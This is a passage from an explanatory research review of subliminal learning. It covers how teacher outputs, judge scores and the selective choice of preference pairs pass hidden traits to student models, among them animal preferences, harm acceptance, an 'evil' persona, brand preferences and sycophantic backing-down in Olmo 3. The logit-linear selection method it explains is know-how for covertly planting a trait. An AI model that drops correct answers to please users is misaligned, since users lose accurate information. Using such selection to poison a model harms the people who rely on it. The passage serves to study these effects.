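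Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with artificial ones that kept only how often each number appeared. The artificial sequences retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. These results conflict with the shuffling test on the larger GPT model, so different models may well carry a preference in different ways.

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text that the student writes, gave more consistent results. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and some of the models had billions of parameters. Part of the signal is easier to explain here, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and those can favour "bear" even where the text never mentions one. In a related test, transfer dropped drastically when the researchers excluded animal names from the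 training objective.

### Does contradictory text block the transfer?

Gisler and colleagues tried this in March 2026, with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love dolphins and then had it paraphrase sentences as faithfully as possible. Some sentences had nothing to do with animals, while others insulted dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning, and they trained the student on 10,000 of the rest.

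After training on unrelated sentences, the dolphin student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student whose teacher had no favourite. After training on the insults, it chose them 18.1 points more often. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. A second judge and manual checks found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insults in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases, too few to easily explain the result.

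Contradictory text did not block transfer, but it was a fairly weak obstacle. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults liked dolphins no less than before, so the insults had no effect of their own. Gisler and colleagues suggest that contradiction might work better in a task that asks the model for its opinion. A developer could reasonably expect training data to block transfer better if it included other teachers repeatedly giving a different answer when asked for their favourite animal.

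### Does it happen with ordinary answers?

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, distilled correct answers to science and reasoning questions, which is closer to normal practice than training on random numbers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it, using only 22 scenarios for each. Both copies then answered the same exam-style questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so the students' data differed in wording but not in subject or correctness.

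The students then faced scenarios in which an AI manager could reach its target only by risking harm to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, a model from a different family, the figures were 52% and 28%. Both students also improved on unseen exam questions, so a developer looking only at exam scores would have been satisfied with either teacher.

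The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral-Small, and almost absent in Granite. The students also did not consistently differ in how often they complied with harmful requests. The teachers were deliberately given extreme attitudes, and an ordinary teacher's leanings may be milder. Still, this is the best evidence that correct, innocuous answers can pass a disposition from one model family to another.

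Much of the difference between the students came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training objective, the gap between the Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink either gap appreciably.

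Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect and added a new one, so a model used to tidy up the wording is also a provider. After training on the unaltered teacher's answers, the Qwen student's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points when Ministral-8B had rewritten them and rose by 18.6 points when Granite had.

### How did Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 combine their sources?

Olmo 3's developers gathered prompts from other groups' open collections, filtered them, and had models generate the reasoning. The mathematics prompts, for example, came from OpenThoughts3 and SYNTHETIC-2.

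QwQ-32B mostly covered mathematics and code, while DeepSeek R1 mostly covered chat and safety, so a model could have inherited different things from each. Visible leanings on questions of taste and opinion would have come mostly from R1, however many mathematics answers QwQ-32B supplied. QwQ-32B could still have influenced opinions through the hidden route that Tang and Yen found, since its answers were much like the ones in their experiment, but nobody appears to have tested this.

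Olmo 3 also had an earlier teacher. Ettinger and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct, a finished assistant, to write quizzes, debates, flashcards and other exercises about long documents for the last part of pretraining. The "base" model had therefore learned from an assistant before SFT began, and anyone comparing checkpoints from before and after SFT would attribute any leaning from that source to pretraining.

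Olmo 3's reasoning data also builds on the open data released with Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's earlier family of models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used distillation of this kind. A collection like Olmo 3's can therefore include material that has already been through one or more rounds of machine writing and selection.

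### Which teacher's leanings survive mixing?

The toy model gives a rough answer for hidden preferences. Suppose two teachers start from the student's weights, and their biases change those weights by d₁ and d₂. If they write shares p and 1 − p of the answers to similar prompts, a student trained for long enough ends up with a change of

p d₁ + (1 − p) d₂

When data from two teachers is mixed, any bias they share survives in full. Opposing biases cancel if each teacher supplies half the data, and a bias that only one teacher has is scaled down to that teacher's share. Mixing teachers therefore helps most when their biases are unrelated. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which mixing data from differently biased teachers inhibited subliminal learning, but considers it unlikely that a developer will have several equally capable teachers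 with unrelated biases. That seems right, since many teachers learned from similar web text and some may have learned from each other.

The same paper tested dilution by replacing 5% to 20% of a biased teacher's data with answers from the untrained student, which was unbiased. The preference weakened, but the student's abilities also improved less, as expected when some of the training data came from the student itself. Tang and Yen instead replaced answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the original version of the same teacher. Harm avoidance rose, with no significant change in accuracy. Dilution may therefore have little effect on the student's abilities if the developer has a clean teacher as capable as the biased one, but such a developer may have no reason to use the biased teacher.

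In other experiments, Dong and colleagues told a single teacher to love both an animal and a plant. The preference named first in the instruction passed to the student more readily, while the other was weak until the dataset grew larger. When they combined data from teachers given the two preferences in opposite orders, students acquired both more evenly. Dong and colleagues warn that checks on each part of a dataset may therefore fail to predict what a student learns from the whole.

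Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers pairs of favourite colours. When the two colours shifted the teacher's activations in opposed directions, the student's preference for one rose and its preference for the other fell in 58% of cases, compared with 22% when the shifts were in similar directions. A student therefore doesn't necessarily inherit both preferences in weakened form, because one can push the other below its starting level.

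These experiments all involve favourite things. Research on ordinary multi-teacher distillation mostly addresses a different question. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025), for instance, trains a system to choose the best teacher for each prompt and compares the resulting students on mathematics, instruction-following and similar tests. A more useful experiment here would give several teachers different political or commercial leanings, mix their everyday answers in varying proportions, and measure each leaning in the student. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

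### Does a small share matter in a large dataset?

More data from a biased teacher makes its preference clearer in the student. Dong and colleagues trained students on number sequences from teachers with 16 different favourite animals. The teacher's animal had gained more than every alternative in only 2 of the 16 cases after 1,000 examples, but in 14 after 40,000. Students trained on small datasets often learned only an approximate version of the preference, so a teacher told to love tigers might produce a student that favoured lions.

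The same pattern appeared with a more worrying trait. A teacher with an "evil" system prompt wrote number sequences, and judge models rated the student's answers to 300 open questions. They rated 11% of the answers unsafe after the student had trained on 10,000 examples and 34% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control student. A developer who first tested a small sample of the data could have badly underestimated the effect of the full set.

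A teacher that supplied just 2% of Olmo 3's 2.3 million SFT examples would contribute 46,000, more than the largest dataset in Dong's animal tests. But those tests used only the biased teacher's data, and in a mixture the other examples counteract that teacher's influence. In the toy model, if all the other sources are unbiased, the student's change approaches p times d. Adding more data in the same proportions moves the change closer to that limit but never past it.

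In Cloud's owl result, the rate rose from 12% to 60%, a shift of about 2.4 in log-odds. If the shift shrinks in proportion to the teacher's share of the data, a 20% share would raise the rate from 12% to 18%, and a 2% share to only about 12.5%. Proportional shrinkage is a guess, and a real network may not respond so evenly. The estimate also assumes that the other teachers have no bias about owls. If they all have a slight bias in the same direction, their small contributions add up.

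### Why does a missing record of origin matter?

If a preference can pass through numbers, faithful paraphrases or correct exam answers, reading the data may not reveal it. Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly. Dong and colleagues recommend tracking both the source model and the conditions under which it wrote. A system prompt can create the preference without appearing in the data, so recording only the model's name may not be enough.

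Testing the teacher also has limits. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that mentioned this preference. When the mentions were moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers preferred bears about as strongly, but their students acquired substantially less of the preference. Teachers with similar test results can therefore pass on different amounts of a preference, possibly because of differences in their own training data.

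Outsiders often can't examine that data, or even the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how laboratories often train a large model for internal use and use it to make training data for other models. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher can recite its own training data, any student trained on its outputs is exposed to that data. An example labelled as the teacher's output might therefore have been written by a contractor at another company. Labels can also be wrong when a contractor submits a chatbot's text as human writing.

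A student's preference doesn't reliably identify the teacher it came from. Zhao and Zhong found that in 75% of their tests, the student's preference for some other answer rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. For example, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion mainly increased the student's preference for red. An investigator who found that preference and looked for a teacher that favoured red would suspect the wrong model.

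If a developer has recorded which teacher produced each example, they can swap one teacher's answers for another's and see whether the preference disappears. Otherwise, they can still remove examples by topic or style, but each group may contain several teachers' work.

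## Can a judge's choices pass on a preference the data never mentions?

A judge model only chooses between answers or scores them. It adds no text to the training data, so it can't recommend Brooks the way a teacher can. Experiments from 2026 show that its choices can still shift a student's preferences, even when every answer it judges is a list of numbers. Most of the shifts were small, and they depended heavily on how the judge made its choices.

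### A judge that loves cats

In the best-known tests of subliminal learning, a teacher model with a favourite animal writes number sequences to train a student model. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* describes an experiment in which the student writes the sequences instead, and a judge with a favourite animal picks among them. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

For each prompt x, the student continued a number sequence in five ways. The judge computed the probability of each continuation c twice, once under an instruction to love cats and once under a neutral instruction, and scored it by the difference:

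Δs(c) = log p(c | x, love cats) − log p(c | x, neutral)

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. Suppose one list has a log-probability of −39.8 with the cat instruction and −40 without it, while another has −30.1 with it and −30 without it. The first list scores +0.2 and the second −0.1, so the first ranks higher, although the second is more than 10,000 times as probable with or without the instruction.

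To isolate the judge's influence, the researchers trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a control student on pairs from a neutral judge. If the judge's choices carry a liking for cats, the normal student's preference for cats should be stronger than the control's, and the swapped student's should be weaker. Each student chose its favourite from five animals. The table shows how far each student's preference for the judge's favourite differed from the control's, on the study's own scale. The last two columns give the gap between the normal and swapped students.

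| Judge's favourite | Normal student, DPO | Swapped student, DPO | Total effect, DPO | Total effect, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 1.22 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 2.26 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

DPO had a much larger effect than SFT for two of the three animals, probably because the student had written the chosen lists itself and had little to learn from imitating them.

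The totals add up movements in both directions, so they overstate the judge's effect when compared with teacher-text results. Students trained on a biased teacher's numbers exceeded their control by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. By comparison, the judge's choices had about as much effect for cats, more for lions and almost none for pandas. The researchers picked these three animals because the judge already showed some preference for them, so the effect might be weaker for other animals.

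They then repeated the procedure, with each trained student writing new lists for the same judge. The total effect grew for all three animals under SFT, but shrank under DPO, from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats. So the effect of a judge's preference doesn't always build up from one round to the next.

### What if the judge simply says which answer it prefers?

Subtracting the verdict of a neutral copy of the judge removes nearly every influence on the judge's score, such as how natural a list looks, except the preference itself. Ordinary raters don't make this subtraction. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that the part shared by all judges made up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their experiments, which left at most 4% for the favourite animal.

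*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* also includes a more realistic test, in which the judge read two lists and named the one it preferred. The table shows the share of questions on which the normal student gave the judge's favourite a higher probability than the swapped student did. If there were no effect, the share would be about 50%.

| How the judge chose (all with DPO) | Cat | Lion | Panda |
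|---|---|---|---|
| By the difference in log-probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| By answering, with the preference in its instructions | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| By answering, with the preference trained in as well | 2% | 84% | 62% |

In the second row, the students moved in the wrong direction for all three animals. A judge with a trained-in preference did better for lions and perhaps pandas, but not for cats. The judge's choices clearly changed the students, but not reliably towards the animal it was supposed to prefer. The researchers call these results preliminary. They also made it easier to pass on a preference by instructing the judge to follow its "inner preferences", whereas a developer would normally ask for the better answer.

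### A judge that only gives scores

Kim and Choi's experiment of October 2026 drops the subtraction and uses a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO favours answers that score above their group's average, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The student wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, under rules that excluded the animals' names. A judge with a favourite animal assigned each list a log-probability, which was the list's reward.

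Without a neutral judge to subtract, the favourite animal's effect is buried under everything else the training does. Kim and Choi recovered it by running the training in pairs. Both runs in a pair began with the same student and prompts, but one judge loved sloths, say, and the other loved lemurs. Let B be the log-probability the student gives to "sloth" minus the one it gives to "lemur", averaged over 40 questions about its preferences. The measure of transfer is then

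S = ½ × [ (change in B under the sloth judge) − (change in B under the lemur judge) ]

In one setting, B fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Comparing the two runs shows that the sloth-loving judge made the fall smaller, with S at about +0.09. Anyone who saw only the first run would conclude that this judge had made the student like sloths less.

Why would a score for a list of numbers affect sloths at all? The first training step changes B by roughly

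η × Σ A(c) × k(c)

where η is the step size and the sum covers all the lists c. A(c) is how far a list's score lies above its group's average, in standard deviations, and k(c) is how much B rises when training makes that list more probable. The judge's preference therefore moves the student only if the lists it favours also tend to have a positive k. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

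1. *Emission:* the judge's favourite animal changes how it scores the lists.
2. *Absorption:* the lists that benefit are ones that raise the student's own preference for that animal.
3. *Transfer:* the small changes accumulate over 80 training steps.
4. *Behaviour:* the new preference shows up in the student's answers.

The experiment covered 48 settings, combining two small students (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B), two ways of giving the judge a favourite animal, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two settings were dropped because the student broke the format rules too often. In 17 of the other 46, the students showed a statistically significant shift towards the judge's favourite, after correction for the number of tests. Six of these 17 used only numbers. No setting showed a significant shift the other way. The remaining 29 settings don't rule out an effect, since some had only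 eight pairs of runs.

The shifts were tiny. A typical S of 0.035 means the odds of one animal's name against the other differ by about 7% between the two runs. When Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve settings, the choice of animal moved towards the judge's favourite in two, by less than one percentage point, and neither result was significant after correction.

Another test gives good evidence that the judge's preference caused the shifts. In two settings, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained both students on the average score. The students changed as much overall as before, but the difference between them disappeared.

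### What do the scores respond to?

The judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. The animal's name also made each judge favour larger or smaller numbers, in a pattern unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

Changing "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's instructions left most of these number preferences in place. Kim and Choi retrained six settings with different wordings. Transfer appeared in five when the judge was told it loved the animal, in three when it was told it hated the animal, and in two when it had only read about it. Much of the effect apparently came from having the animal's name in the instructions. If so, a judge told not to favour Nike might still pass on a preference for it, because the word "Nike" is in its instructions, but nobody has tested this.

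These associations are accidental, which may also explain why transfer depended on the judge being the student's own model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from the other model family, the favourite animal still affected the judge's scores in 45 of the 46 settings, but the judge favoured different lists, and no setting showed significant transfer. Larger judges with 8 billion parameters did no better, even when they came from the student's own family. Across all settings combined, transfer was clearly stronger when judge and student were the same model, though other judges may still have small effects.

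Kim and Choi also tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again with the student writing only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, the students' preferences had shifted significantly in six of twelve settings, but in two of those six they had moved away from the judge's. In the clearest case, a judge that preferred harshness made Qwen3-1.7B more inclined to describe itself as harsh. Even so, the choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by at most one percentage point.

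This experiment is closer to ordinary training than the previous one, but its reward is still unusual. Developers generally ask a judge for a grade, whereas Kim and Choi used the exact log-probability of the text. Replacing the eight scores with their ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the lists is what matters. A grade from 1 to 10 would often give several lists the same mark, losing their order. Some of the preference might still get through over enough examples, but the experiment doesn't test this.

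### How ordinary pairs can favour a trait

Real preference data consists of answers in natural language, and these offer many more ways for a preference to hide. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that a trait can come from the selection of pairs alone. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a large collection of preference pairs and a system prompt s that describes a trait, such as loving owls. For a prompt x with chosen answer A and rejected answer B, a model computes

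w = [ log p(A | x, s) − log p(B | x, s) ] − [ log p(A | x) − log p(B | x) ]

A positive w means that the owl instruction strengthens the model's preference for the chosen answer. The calculation is the same as the cat judge's score for A minus its score for B, but here the labels already exist. The method changes the dataset only by removing pairs. It adjusts for answer length, keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them with DPO.

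According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a seminar slide deck, the researchers used OLMo 2 7B to select from Tülu 2.5, a public collection of preference pairs. They first removed examples directly related to the trait. The resulting students behaved as if they had received the system prompt. Depending on the trait, they favoured an animal, replied in a language absent from the data, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes based on a talk by one of the researchers, explains the reasoning behind the method.

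It rests on an approximation. Suppose a list of numbers φ(s) can represent each system prompt, and another list ψ(x, r) can represent each prompt with its response r, so that

log p(r | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, r)

As before, the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Tests on real models suggest about 10,000 entries capture much of the pattern. An owl instruction corresponds to a direction, which is φ(s) minus the list for an empty system prompt. The value w measures how well a pair matches that direction. Almost every pair matches it slightly, positively or negatively, even though most pairs have nothing to do with owls. In an ordinary dataset these matches largely cancel. If someone keeps only the pairs with positive matches, the matches add up and training moves the student in the owl direction.

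Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that preference pairs suit this method better than SFT examples do, because the differences between chosen and rejected answers point in more varied directions. SFT data tends to pull the model towards the skill it is meant to teach.

### Could chance do the same?

An unbiased provider's choices are unlikely to favour any trait much by accident, even if nearly every pair matches every trait a little. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used the method to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000. If the scores follow a bell curve, the selected pairs average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A random set of 25,000 would typically differ from the mean by 1/√25,000, or about 0.006 standard deviations, which is some 350 times smaller. Across a million independent traits, a random set's best match would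 still be only about 0.03 standard deviations above the mean.

A consistent taste, by contrast, acts like a weak version of the selection. A vendor that prefers formal answers favours the direction for formality, along with any trait that overlaps with it. That might include a preference for established companies, though this example is a guess. The calculation also measures distance from the collection's average, which may itself be skewed.

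The effect also transfers between models. Hu and colleagues used the small OLMo 2 1B to select pairs that favoured sycophancy or misaligned behaviour, then trained that model and four others, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on those pairs. The selected pairs strengthened the intended trait more than random pairs did. Syla and Li explain such transfer by the theory's assumption that different models represent prompts and responses in similar ways.

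The type of text probably explains why this seems to conflict with Kim and Choi's result for judges from another family. A link between sloths and large numbers is a quirk of one model, whereas a link between flattery and an enthusiastic tone comes from human writing, which every language model has learned from. A preference that depends on a link from human writing can therefore have much the same meaning in the judge and the student.

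### Sycophancy from neutral pairs in Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* attributes much of the increase in Olmo 3's sycophancy during DPO to the models that wrote its preference pairs. Nobody had selected those pairs for sycophancy.

The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged the answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandoned, averaged over 11 challenges. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had a rate of 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in the finished model.

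The data contains almost no examples that seem to teach a model to back down. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. They also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 check whether answers agreed with an opinion in the user's message, and about 6% of both chosen and rejected answers did. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data discourages sycophancy.

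To find the cause, the researchers kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint the same but changed which models wrote the answers. Comparisons of checkpoints lack this provider swap. The table gives four of their results, with each model's own sycophancy rate in brackets.

| Wrote the chosen answers | Wrote the rejected answers | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
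| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

The first row shows the combination Olmo 3's developers used. The student trained on it became almost three times as sycophantic as the model that wrote the chosen answers. Llama 3.1 8B is far more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B, but it had little effect when paired with another sycophantic model. The difference in sycophancy between the two writers mattered more than how sycophantic either one was.

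DPO's mathematics gives a reason. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) )

where y is an answer and the two probabilities are those that the writers give it. Behaviour that is much more common in the first model than in the second earns a large reward, even if it is fairly rare in both. The researchers therefore compared each student's sycophancy with the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates. Across 15 pairs of writers, this one number accounted for 76% of the variation.

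SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from a contrast between good and bad answers gave rates from 32.4% to 44.5%, although the students trained with two of these methods often failed to give a readable answer. The cat judge's choices had also had a far stronger effect under DPO than under SFT.

The signal also appears to be spread thinly across the data, which fits the theory of many weak matches. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. The top 25,000 pairs chosen by logit-linear selection worked little or no better than a random 25,000, so the method did not find an especially sycophantic subset. An attempt to filter out the responsible examples also failed.

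The experiment has some gaps. Bigger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so a student may be learning some broader habit of capable models that includes backing down. Reversing the labels also did wider damage, lowering the student's score on the full exam from about 58% to 39%, mostly because it often failed to give a clear answer in the space allowed. The increase also depends on the type of challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, and 96.7% of the time afterwards. The researchers studied only students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and this kind of sycophancy.

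### What does this mean for human raters and large models?

A human rater shares no weights with the model and can't compute the log-probability of a list of numbers. The closest stand-ins in these experiments are judges from another model family, which produced no detectable transfer, and judges that state their choice, which produced erratic results. A contractor's fondness for cats is therefore very unlikely to reach a model through number lists.

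Contractors compare answers rather than number lists, and the tone, length and structure of those answers mean something to people and models alike. Logit-linear selection shows that choosing among such answers can give a model a trait that none of them mentions. Nobody has shown that a real group of raters chooses consistently enough for this to happen, and there is some evidence against it. Ali and colleagues found that differences between groups of raters affected only the quality they had rated. Raters can also pass on a preference more directly, for example by picking the answer that recommends their favourite brand.

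The riskiest way to use a model as a judge is probably for a developer to have one of its own models judge a closely related one. Kim and Choi's experiment shows that a preference can pass from judge to student this way, but the students had under 2 billion parameters and trained for only 80 steps. A production run lasts much longer, which could let small shifts accumulate. But real answers differ in accuracy and usefulness, and those differences would outweigh a faint preference even more than differences between number lists do. The animal experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

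The sycophancy result is stronger evidence, because it comes from the actual data and training method of a released model, without a planted preference. But it is more about writers than judges, because no judge chose between the answers in the pairs that raised sycophancy most. When Olmo 3 was trained only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged, with answers from many models, its sycophancy rate was 21.1%. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came entirely from a GPT judge choosing among many models' answers, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. With answers to the same prompts from the two Qwen models instead, it rose to 27.0%.

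## Where do a model's brand preferences come from?

The preference pairs that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic during DPO also changed which brands it recommends, although hardly any of the pairs contain a brand recommendation. Parikh found this in October 2026 while investigating why models name one brand and recommend another.

### From Nike to Brooks

Parikh asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. In 26 of them, the brand that models recommended most often differed from the one they named most often. The named brands are market leaders, while the recommended brands are mostly niche or specialist. Models from competing companies largely agree on both.

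The size of the difference depends on the question. The last row of the table compares asking the model to name a brand with asking it to list brands first and then pick one.

| Change in the question | Categories where the most common brand changed | How often a model kept its usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| From "name" to "choose" | 14% | 73% |
| From "name" to "recommend" | 38% | 57% |
| From "name" to picking from a list | 64% | 30% |

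Chance explains little of a model's brand preferences. When Parikh split repeated answers to the same question into two halves, the most common brand differed between the halves in at most 1% of categories, and models gave their usual answer about 85% of the time. Exact phrasing matters less than what the user asks for. In a test of 14 models, two rewordings of the request for a recommendation left the most common brand unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories.

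Models named no brand in 58% of their replies when asked outright which running shoe brand they would pick, so that question mostly measures whether they will name a brand at all. The two-step question avoids this problem.

### Do other studies find the same taste?

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest support. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, 40 times per model. The models favoured premium brands such as Patagonia and Arc'teryx for hiking jackets, and DeWalt and Milwaukee for drills. They never named L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer among the jackets, or Craftsman or Black+Decker among the drills. Other categories showed no such pattern, and how readily consumers think of a brand had little to do with its position, except to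 some extent for cruises.

The models had learned about the missing brands. Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists when prompts described a particular shopper and job, and in 81% when they borrowed language from Craftsman's own marketing. This fits Parikh's conclusion that a recommendation depends less on what a model has learned about a brand than on whether the brand matches the model's preferences.

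Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, seem to contradict this. They put 80 shopping questions about the Italian market to three AI search engines and found that the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Popularity helped a brand about equally with web search on or off.

But Monaco and colleagues counted every brand in an answer, whereas Parikh looked at the final pick. If a model lists Nike, Adidas and Brooks and then recommends Brooks, Nike is still counted as a mention. Brooks may also count as popular in a comparison of more than a thousand brands. In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues changed only the names on a product page. Invented brand and product names lowered the page by 0.44 places in a ranking of five, but a better-known real brand had no significant advantage over a lesser-known one. Models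 may therefore rank products with unfamiliar names lower without particularly favouring famous brands.

The same difference between lists and picks complicates the results of Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*. In March 2025 they asked three models 2,070 realistic questions and recorded the top five recommendations in each answer. For running shoes, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash listed Brooks most often (70%), while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 listed Nike most often (86% and 73%). All three models listed American shoe brands three to five times as often as European ones, but a preference for American brands can't explain a switch from Nike to Brooks, since both are American.

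Brand preferences matter most when a model has little other information about the products. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions, only one of them from a real brand. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, but they chose a rival with an invented name half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Across all their conditions, brand accounted for 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82% for ratings, prices and reviews. Someone who asks for a good running shoe gives the model none of that information, so brand preference can determine the recommendation.

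Models show brand preferences in coding as well as shopping. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models writing code favour certain service providers, such as Google, and sometimes replace the service a user had already chosen.

These studies tested finished models, so they can't show when a preference formed. Parikh compared the checkpoints of three Allen Institute models to find out.

### When does the preference form?

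Some of a model's brand preference is already present after pretraining. Every base model was more likely to choose the brand that the 102 models recommend over the brand they name when it was asked for a recommendation than when it was asked to name a brand. For the base model of Tülu 3 8B, asking for a recommendation multiplied the odds of the recommended brand relative to the named one by about 6. The factor was still about 6 after SFT, rose to about 12 after DPO, and fell to 9 or 10 after reinforcement learning.

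SFT also mostly didn't change which brand the models picked from a list, but DPO changed it in all three models. The table shows how many percentage points the pick moved towards the recommended brand, and how much DPO multiplied the effect of asking for a recommendation directly.

| Model | Change in pick during DPO (90% interval) | Multiplier for direct answers (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +24 points (16 to 33) | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.9) |
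| Tülu 3 8B | +11 points (6 to 16) | 2.1 (1.4 to 3.3) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +16 points (7 to 25) | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Every interval excludes the value for no effect, and both measures show an effect in the same direction. The largest model is a partial exception to the claim about SFT, because its direct answers also shifted strongly at that stage, although its pick from a list did not.

A further check weakens the result for Olmo 3 7B. The picks above come from the probabilities the models assigned to each brand. Parikh also had the models write out their picks, using lists that the SFT checkpoint had produced, and compared the written picks with the probabilities on the same lists.

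| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Probabilities | 37% | 51% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Written picks | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Probabilities | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Written picks | 38% | 49% | 55% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Probabilities | 45% | 58% | 58% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Written picks | 46% | 61% | 61% |

Olmo 3 7B's written picks barely changed during DPO and rose by six points during reinforcement learning. Parikh notes that a tuned model's first-token probabilities can differ from what it goes on to write. Users see the written answer, so the 24-point figure probably overstates DPO's effect on this model in practice. The other two models changed clearly during DPO on both measures.

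All three models come from one institute, and other companies' models may acquire the preference at a different stage.

### A quarter of a million pairs with hardly any brands

Olmo 3's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs. Parikh searched it for recommendation requests in the 26 categories and counted which brand each answer mentioned first. The market leader came first in five chosen answers and five rejected ones. In Tülu 3's preference data, it came first in ten chosen answers and eleven rejected ones. DPO therefore has almost no difference to learn from in either dataset.

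The SFT data contains a few more such answers, but they put the market leader first more often than the recommended brand (43 times versus 8 in Olmo 3's data, and 16 versus 2 in Tülu 3's). If the models had simply copied brands from their later training, they should have become more likely to recommend Nike.

DPO also moved models towards recommended brands that never appear in the preference data. It changed preferences for things other than brands too. For example, when asked to choose a sauce, the models switched from ketchup to pesto.

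The sycophancy experiments make such an effect less mysterious. They used the same Olmo 3 data and found a strong signal spread thinly over pairs that looked neutral. Hu and colleagues also passed traits on to Olmo 3 7B by selecting ordinary preference pairs. So pairs about essays and computer code could favour Brooks if the chosen answers regularly share a feature with text that recommends it. It is still unknown what that feature might be.

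### Did the judge supply the taste?

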